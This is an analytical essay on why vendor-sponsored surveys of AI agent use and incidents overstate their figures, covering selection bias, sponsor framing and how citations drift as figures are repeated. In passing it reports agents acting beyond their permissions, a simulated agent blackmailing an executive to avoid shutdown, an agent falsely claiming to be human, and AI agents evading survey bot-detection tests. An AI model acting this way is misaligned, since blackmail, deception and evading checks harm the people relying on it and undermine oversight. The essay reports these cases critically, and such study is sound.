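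Weighting by employment explains less of the gap than those numbers suggest. The Census Bureau added detailed questions on AI to its own survey that winter. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes the responses, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census and Atlanta figures. The mix of industries also matters. In the Richmond Fed podcast *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), John Haltiwanger, an economist who worked on the Census study, says that limiting the data to larger firms in industries that use AI heavily gives rates of 50 to 70 percent.

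Some of the remaining difference may come from asking executives. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Executives may know about projects that other respondents don't, but Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

SailPoint reports no weighting, so its 82 percent depends on which sizes of company happened to respond and is not a share of firms or of workers. Suppose that 90 percent of companies with more than 10,000 employees use agents, and 60 percent of those with 1,000 to 10,000 do. Since 42 percent of SailPoint's respondents came from the larger group, the unweighted figure would be 73 percent. If only one in ten companies with at least 1,000 employees has more than 10,000, the true share of companies would be 63 percent.

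The wording of the invitation also affects who answers. SailPoint asked people to take part in a survey on "their company's use of AI agents", and someone whose company had no agents could reasonably have ignored it. In DSIT's 20 test interviews, some firms that didn't use AI felt the survey was not relevant to them when the introduction mentioned it. DSIT rewrote the introduction to be about technology in general, and in a pilot with 50 completed interviews, only one firm refused for lack of interest in the topic. These are small numbers, but vendors rarely publish any evidence on this effect.

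Okta's telephone screening for "relevant experience" may have had a stronger effect. Okta doesn't explain what counted as relevant, but if it meant experience with AI, the screening may have produced much of the 91 percent.

### How 40 percent becomes 67 percent

The same thing can happen to figures on incidents. Suppose a vendor invites 1,000 firms to a survey about problems with agents, and 400 of them, or 40 percent, have had an incident. The topic matters more to those firms, so 30 percent of them answer, compared with 10 percent of the others. The vendor receives 120 answers from firms with an incident and 60 from firms without one, and reports that

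120 / (120 + 60) = 0.67, or 67 percent

of firms have had an incident. Everyone told the truth, and nobody wrote a leading question.

In general, if the true share is p and affected firms are k times as likely to answer, the survey reports kp / (kp + 1 − p). The number of firms invited does not appear in the formula, so inviting more of them doesn't help:

| Firms invited | Answers | Reported share | Margin of error, if the sample were random |
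|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 180 | 67 percent | 6.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1,800 | 67 percent | 2.2 points |
| 100,000 | 18,000 | 67 percent | 0.7 points |

The larger surveys have small margins of error, which make the wrong answer look more certain. The vendor would do better to spend its money persuading the uninterested firms to reply. If 30 percent of each group answered, 120 of the 300 respondents would report an incident, which matches the true rate of 40 percent.

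A survey of small businesses shows that a large sample can still be unrepresentative. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 American business owners, all graduates of its program for small businesses. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86 percent used AI. The standard formula would give a margin of error of 1.4 points, yet no size class of firm in the Census data reaches even half that 86 percent. The Census Bureau's two-week window doesn't explain the difference, because The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 63 percent of the owners who used AI did so daily, which is 54 percent of the whole sample. Owners who sign up for a business program are probably keener than most to try new tools, and The Tribune notes that the findings don't describe small firms in general.

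The formula can also be run backwards to estimate how strong the selection must have been. If 60 percent of companies with at least 1,000 employees used agents in the spring of 2025, companies with agents would have had to be

(0.82 / 0.18) / (0.60 / 0.40) = 3.0

times as likely to answer SailPoint's survey as the others. An invitation that names the topic could plausibly do that. For Okta's 91 percent, if the true share was 36 percent, DSIT's rate for any AI at large British firms, the ratio is 18. Interest in the topic would rarely have so strong an effect, but screening could. Part of the difference could also come from how the two surveys defined their terms.

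Official surveys have the same weakness in a milder form. About 10 percent of the businesses approached answered the Census Bureau's questions on AI, and 9 percent answered DSIT's. If firms that use AI were more willing to respond, their estimates of AI use are too high as well. But the Census survey is mostly about matters such as sales, prices and hiring, so a firm's use of AI probably has little to do with whether it replies.

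### When a sample of large firms is the right one

A vendor could reply that the share of all firms is the wrong comparison. More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, and few of those have a help desk, let alone an agent that can reset accounts. If agents are concentrated in large firms, informed staff at those firms are the right people to ask.

SailPoint's 82 percent may be roughly right for the biggest companies in its sample. In the Census study, AI use reached 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, and Microsoft's usage data show active agents at more than 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies. How much respondents know about their firm's AI use also matters. The ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI, and in the Census survey, 10 to 11 percent of respondents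 did not know whether their firm used it.

There is weaker evidence that agents in particular are concentrated in large firms. DSIT reported that agent use differed by industry but not by firm size, though it had too few agent users to detect a size difference reliably. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 18 percent used agentic AI. This seems to be a share of the owners who used AI, which would be about 15 percent of the whole sample. That is well below the vendors' figures from a year earlier, even though these owners were unusually keen on AI.

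Recruiting too many firms with agents does not distort figures about firms that already have agents, such as which kinds of data their agents reach or whether the firms have written a policy for them. Those figures should exclude firms without agents anyway. SailPoint's 80 percent figure for unintended actions is most likely based only on firms with agents.

Even then, the figure is too high if firms that have had trouble are more likely to answer than other firms with agents. No official survey asks about incidents, so there is nothing to check this against, but the formula shows how much it could matter:

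| If affected firms were | SailPoint: any unintended action | Cequence: measurable impact |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to answer | 80 percent | 29 percent |
| Twice as likely | 67 percent | 17 percent |
| Three times as likely | 57 percent | 12 percent |

SailPoint's figure would still be a majority in the last row, so the claim that most large firms with agents have seen an unintended action would hold even with fairly strong selection. The share reporting actual harm, which is the figure a firm most needs when deciding how much to spend on controls, would fall by more than half.

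The reply doesn't support SailPoint's statement that 82 percent of "organizations" use agents, because SailPoint surveyed only companies with at least 1,000 employees. It hardly applies to Okta, which surveyed executives from companies of all sizes.

Nor does it justify multiplying a survey average by the number of firms in a country. Gravitee arrived at 3 million agents by assuming that every American and British firm with at least 250 employees had an average of 36.9. If that average really describes firms that use agents, it should apply only to them. In the latest official figures, about 41 percent of such firms in the United States and 49 percent in the United Kingdom use AI of any kind, which gives

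36.9 × (0.41 × 77,000 + 0.49 × 8,250) = 1.3 million.

On that assumption, Gravitee's total is more than twice the maximum implied by the official figures, and the true number would be even lower if some firms that use AI have no agents.

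## What sponsorship and repetition do to the figures

Even a survey of suitable people can mislead readers, because the sponsor chooses the questions and which answers to announce, and other publishers often change the wording when they repeat the result. Both problems have affected the best-known figures on AI agents.

### What the sponsors sell

Each of the main sponsors sells a remedy for the problem its survey found.

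| Sponsor | What it sells | What it controlled | Problem the survey found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | Identity security software | The aims, the published report and the press release | Agents reach the wrong data, and fewer than half of firms have policies for them |
| Okta | Identity management | The commission and the published article | Few firms have a strategy for non-human identities |
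| Zenity | Security software for agents | The funding and, with the Cloud Security Alliance, the questionnaire | Agents exceed their permissions, and firms are slow to notice |
| Token Security | Software that discovers agents | The funding and, with the Alliance, the questionnaire | Firms keep finding agents they didn't know about |
| Cequence | Protection for applications, programming interfaces and agents | The commission and the press release | Firms check agents' authorization too late |

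The match doesn't prove bias, because a company that believes firms manage identities badly will build identity software and ask about identities, and it may be right. But the sponsor's business limits which remedies a survey is likely to recommend. SailPoint concludes that organizations "must implement specialized identity security solutions", although it never asked respondents to compare access governance with any other remedy. Cequence Security's download page for the EMA survey offers advice on enforcing control "at the moment an agent acts", followed by a datasheet for its own AI gateway.

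An identity company would lose business if firms decided that agents were useless or that they were safe. Sponsors therefore probably lean toward reporting high adoption as well as weak governance. Okta, for example, called its 91 percent adoption figure "staggering" and reported that 84 percent of leaders had seen higher productivity from agents.

Analyst firms have interests too. Gartner sells advice to companies that buy technology and to companies that make it. In its release on canceled projects, Gartner advertised a conference and referred clients to a report on avoiding failure with agents. It also predicted that by 2028 agents would make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions, up from none in 2024, and that a third of business software would include agents. A manager who believes that agents will soon be everywhere and that many projects will fail has a good reason to pay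 for advice. But Gartner has less reason than a security vendor to exaggerate any one danger, and its estimate that only about 130 agent vendors are real is unlikely to have pleased the vendors among its customers.

### What an independent research firm leaves open

Dimensional Research, AlphaSights and EMA are separate companies from their clients, which makes it less likely that a sponsor invented respondents or altered the counts. But a sponsor may still have chosen the subject, approved the questions or written the headline. A research firm also wants its clients to hire it again. In SailPoint's report, Dimensional Research describes its work as "practical marketing research" for technology companies.

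The choice of headline matters a great deal. A company that sells agents, and so wants buyers to feel safe, could have announced quite different results from the same answers:

| Survey | What the sponsor or its partner announced | What a seller of agents could have announced |
|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | 44 percent of companies have policies for agents | 97 percent have a policy or expect to have one |
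| EMA for Cequence | Agents acted out of scope at 65 percent of enterprises | About 70 percent know of no measurable impact from an out-of-scope action |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 53 percent had agents exceed their permissions | 53 percent did not report a security incident involving an agent in the past year |

The figures on the right are as accurate as those on the left, and as selective.

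Picking the most alarming result also exaggerates it slightly, because extreme results are partly luck. Suppose a survey asks 353 randomly chosen people 20 questions, and the true share is 50 percent for each. The standard error is 2.7 points, and the highest of the 20 results will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, so the headline figure will be about 5 points above the truth. Cequence added 36 points by counting near misses, so what a sponsor counted is a bigger concern than luck.

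Zenity gave up more control than most sponsors, since the Cloud Security Alliance collected and analyzed the answers. Still, the Alliance's list of findings calls scope violations "now routine" because only 8 percent of respondents said they never happen. The Alliance's press release also lists a press contact for Zenity beside its own. The Alliance is a nonprofit, but vendors pay for surveys like this one, so it has reason to keep them satisfied.

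Okta's newsroom reported that 85 percent of leaders consider identity and access management, the product Okta sells, "vital" to adopting AI. That figure combines the 52 percent who answered "very important" with the 33 percent who answered only "important". An outside consultant had analyzed the answers, but the consultant's independence could not prevent this change in wording because the newsroom wrote the article afterward.

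### Direct evidence of a sponsor's influence

There is good evidence that sponsors affect how results are described. The Alliance announced violations at 53 percent of organizations, while Zenity's chief executive, who had the same 445 answers, spoke of nine in ten.

Evidence that sponsors change the answers themselves is much weaker. EMA's survey for Cequence found a measurable impact at 29 percent of firms, while VentureBeat, which does not sell agent security, found confirmed incidents at 18 percent. The sponsored survey's higher figure is consistent with sponsor influence, but the two surveys also used different wording and samples, so nobody can tell how much of the 11-point gap comes from the sponsor.

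A direct test of the effect of sponsorship would be fairly cheap. A research firm could recruit IT managers and randomly assign half to a questionnaire that a vendor had helped to write and half to one written by researchers with nothing to sell. With about 290 people in each half, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 80 percent in one half and 70 percent in the other. The total, about 580 people, is less than twice the number SailPoint surveyed.

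### Older research on security surveys

Researchers criticized the security industry's surveys long before firms used AI agents. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley examined survey estimates of the money people lose to online crime and concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". Both worked at Microsoft, which sells security products.

Their main objection is that a few exaggerated answers can distort an average. If researchers survey 1,000 people and scale the result up to a population of 200 million, each dollar a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the national total, so one person who claims $50,000 adds $10 billion. Exaggerations don't cancel out, because reported losses can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers out of about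 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate, roughly tripling it.

Percentages are much sturdier. One false answer among SailPoint's 353 changes a percentage by less than 0.3 points. But the objection applies fully to Gravitee's claim that large American and British firms run 3 million agents. Gravitee scaled up the answers of 750 technology chiefs to 85,250 firms, so each agent that a respondent reported became

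85,250 / 750 = 114 agents.

A respondent who typed 1,000 instead of 100 would have added more than 100,000 agents to the total.

Florêncio and Herley also warn that victims may be more eager to answer surveys than other people. They think this happened in Gartner's 2007 phishing survey, which found ten times as many victims as estimates that didn't rely on surveys. A tenfold overstatement is possible only for rare events. SailPoint's 80 percent could be ten times too high only if the true share were 8 percent.

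Small percentages deserve the most suspicion, because a few mistaken answers can outnumber the true ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 3.5 percent of respondents to EMA's survey, or seven of 202, most often first learned of an agent's out-of-scope behavior from a customer or partner. If four respondents chose that answer by mistake, most of the seven reports would be wrong.

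### Respondents who are not what they claim

The surveys also depend on respondents being the IT and security staff they claim to be. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, who found social networks where people trade advice on getting into paid surveys, as well as posts selling worker accounts. Many respondents who looked like bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

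Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, presented an AI agent that gave coherent answers to a survey and passed its tests for inattentive and automated respondents. Surveys about AI agents could therefore include answers generated by agents.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) thought Westwood had overstated the danger. In *Reply to Westwood*, they point out that finishing a survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behavior over time. Westwood's agent had only finished a survey. The journal rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise the company, but their distinction is still fair.

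The risk of AI agents answering a survey depends heavily on the panel. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that caught many agents and rarely flagged people. Every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4 percent of the people. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6 percent at Prolific to 41 percent at MTurk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The other five fell between 8.6 and 19.6 percent.

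Some of the flagged respondents were real people. If 2.4 percent of people and all AI agents fail, a failure rate of 19.6 percent implies that

(0.196 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024) = 0.176,

or about 18 percent of respondents, were agents. The true share may be lower, because people at home can also fail by pasting in text.

The agents' answers shifted the results. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, the flagged respondents' average rating was more than twice as high as everyone else's. They also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests, and the tests never detected it. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. It would therefore lose money on cheap consumer surveys, but it would be profitable on a survey that pays managers $50.

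SailPoint and Okta surveyed people in the spring of 2025, before Westwood's paper appeared, and AlphaSights spoke to Okta's respondents by telephone first. The 2026 surveys are more exposed to AI respondents, and the announcement of EMA's survey for Cequence doesn't mention any check for them.

Companies also sponsor research on survey quality. Prolific funded a study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that used Prolific's own detection tool. The tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth. The low figure suits Prolific, which sells online respondents, but a result that suits its sponsor can still be right. Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities, found the fewest suspicious respondents at Prolific.

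### From "unintended" to "our research"

SailPoint's 80 percent changed both its wording and its apparent source as publishers repeated it.

| Where it appeared | What agents had done | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| SailPoint's questionnaire | An "unintended action" | |
| Conclusion of SailPoint's report | "Unauthorized actions" | SailPoint's survey |
| McKinsey article, October 2025 | "Risky behaviors" | SailPoint, in a footnote |
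| McKinsey podcast | "Risky behavior" | "Our research" |
| Techsoma Africa | "Risky behaviors" | "McKinsey's research" |

In *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, an article from the consulting firm's risk practice, Klein, Lewis and colleagues (2025) write that 80 percent of organizations "say they have encountered risky behaviors". This wording at least makes clear that the figure is self-reported. However, "risky" is their own judgment, and the article's two examples, improper data exposure and unauthorized access to systems, each apply to far fewer than 80 percent.

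McKinsey (2025) reprinted the article in November with the footnote intact. Readers who check the footnote will find SailPoint's name, but they can't tell from the sentence alone that the figure comes from a company that sells identity security. McKinsey has an interest too, since it advises clients on managing AI risks.

In McKinsey's podcast *Trust in the age of agents*, the host, Lucia Rahilly, introduced the 80 percent figure with "Our research shows". The transcript has a footnote at that point, but listeners would not see it. Rahilly then asked Rich Isenberg, who co-wrote the article, for an example of risky behavior. He described an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which an agent blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down, and another case in which an agent insisted to a customer that it was human. Rahilly pointed out that the examples were simulated. Still, a listener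 could easily conclude that 80 percent of organizations had seen similar behavior, when the most common answer in SailPoint's survey was that an agent had opened the wrong system.

Techsoma Africa credited the figure to McKinsey alone. Its article also repeats McKinsey's estimate of the value of agents, so the writer probably worked from the October article and skipped the footnote.

These pages all repeat one survey of 353 people, though a reader who finds all of them might think that several organizations had reached the same result. If one vendor survey should double the odds a reader gives to a claim, four independent surveys would multiply the odds by 2^4, or 16, but four repetitions of one survey should still only double them.

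### From a webinar audience to 3,400 organizations

Repetition made Gartner's forecast of canceled projects look like a survey result, but the poll in Gartner's release asked 3,412 webinar attendees about investment, not cancellations. By the end of July 2025, CDO Magazine (2025) had reported the 19 percent of attendees who said they had made significant investments as 19 percent of "companies".

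MarTech's *Gartner: 40% of agentic AI projects will fail*, an article that the marketing software company Optimove paid for, made a larger change. It claims that Gartner based the prediction on a poll of "more than 3,400 organizations actively investing in the technology". This cannot be true, because only about 2,080 of the attendees polled reported any investment, and about 270 said their organization had made none. Several attendees may also have worked for the same organization.

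Optimove had reasons to make the forecast sound important. The company blames the predicted failures on the people who deploy agents and offers its own approach to marketing as the answer. Its article ends with a company description that cites Optimove's place in a 2024 Gartner ranking.

AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, then cited this advertisement as "MarTech's coverage of the Gartner research". It said the poll was "not a small sample of enthusiasts", although people who choose to attend a technology webinar are likely to be more enthusiastic than most. It also wrote that the 40 percent cancellation rate is "concentrated in" projects that left governance until after launch. Gartner published no such breakdown, and the rate is a forecast for the end of 2027, so it can't show where cancellations were concentrated.

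Some outlets reported the poll correctly. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Over 40% of Agentic AI Projects Expected to Fail by 2027* kept the words "webinar attendees" in the line under its headline. Gartner had plainly identified the respondents that way in its release, so the later mistakes came from writers who relied on one another instead of reading it.

### What readers can check

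The grades in the table are based on what the main sponsors disclosed in SailPoint's full report, Okta's article, Gartner's release, and the announcements and press coverage of the other surveys. The full reports behind those announcements may include more detail.

| Survey | Question wording published? | Base given for each percentage? | Recruitment explained? | "Don't know" offered? | Sponsor's role stated? |
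|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | Yes | No | Partly: job types and payment, but not the source of the list | On some questions, but not on out-of-scope actions | Partly: its aims, but not who wrote the questions |
| Okta, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Not stated | Mostly: not who wrote the questions |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | No | No | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | No | No | No | Not stated | Yes |
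| EMA for Cequence | Partly: some answer options | No | Partly: job titles, company size and regions | Yes, on out-of-scope actions | Partly: not who wrote the questions |
| Gartner's webinar poll | No | Yes | Partly: webinar attendees | Yes, but combined with "wait and see" | Gartner ran it |

The grades measure how much readers can check, not how accurate a survey is. SailPoint's faults are easy to find because it did best on wording. Another survey may have worse faults that outsiders can't see. Marking surveys down only for visible faults rewards sponsors for publishing less.

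Florêncio and Herley recommend giving no weight to surveys that don't disclose their methods. Their rule, applied strictly, would exclude every survey in the table. That makes sense for estimates of financial losses, where two bad answers can triple the result, but it is too strict for percentages of common events. SailPoint's published answers still show that at least half of those asked reported something worse than internet use, but the Alliance's announcement of the Zenity survey doesn't include enough information to calculate a similar minimum.

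Even small disclosures help. TechInformed reports that 71 percent of EMA's respondents worked at organizations headquartered in North America, and 49 percent at organizations with 1,000 to 2,499 employees. A European bank with 40,000 staff can see from these figures that few respondents came from firms like itself. A sponsor could disclose everything listed in the table on one page.

### Sound and unsound uses

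In the vendors' defense, they asked about incidents with agents when few others did. Security companies hear about these incidents early because their customers call them for help. Without their surveys, the evidence from 2025 would be mostly scattered press reports.

An early figure can still be unreliable. Florêncio and Herley quote a review of fourteen cybercrime surveys that criticizes unreliable data "masquerading as reliable data". A bad figure can do more harm than no figure if managers use it to set budgets, or if people conclude from it that nobody needs to pay for a better one.

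The surveys are safest to use when the exact percentage doesn't matter. A security manager can search her own firm's logs for each out-of-scope action on SailPoint's list, checking, for example, whether the help desk agent has opened the personnel system or sent a file outside the firm. SailPoint only has to be right that such actions happen at some firms, because the search gives her facts about her own. Researchers can also reuse the survey questions with improvements, such as a time period and a "don't know" option.

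Comparing answers from the same respondents is often safer than relying on the percentages themselves. Far more of SailPoint's respondents said that IT knew what data AI agents could reach than said that executives knew. An unusual sample would probably have raised or lowered both figures together, and SailPoint, which sells identity software, gains no obvious advantage from the gap between them.

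Using the figures to decide how much to spend is much riskier. Suppose that an out-of-scope action with a measurable impact costs a firm $50,000 on average, and that a tool which would prevent it costs $10,000. If EMA's 29 percent is the firm's risk, the expected loss is

0.29 × $50,000 = $14,500,

and the tool is worth buying. If affected firms were three times as likely to answer the survey, the true share is about 12 percent and the expected loss is $6,000, so the tool costs more than it saves. The $50,000 is invented, because Cequence announced no average loss. It also gave no time period for the 29 percent, so the firm wouldn't know whether to compare the expected loss with one year's subscription or with three.
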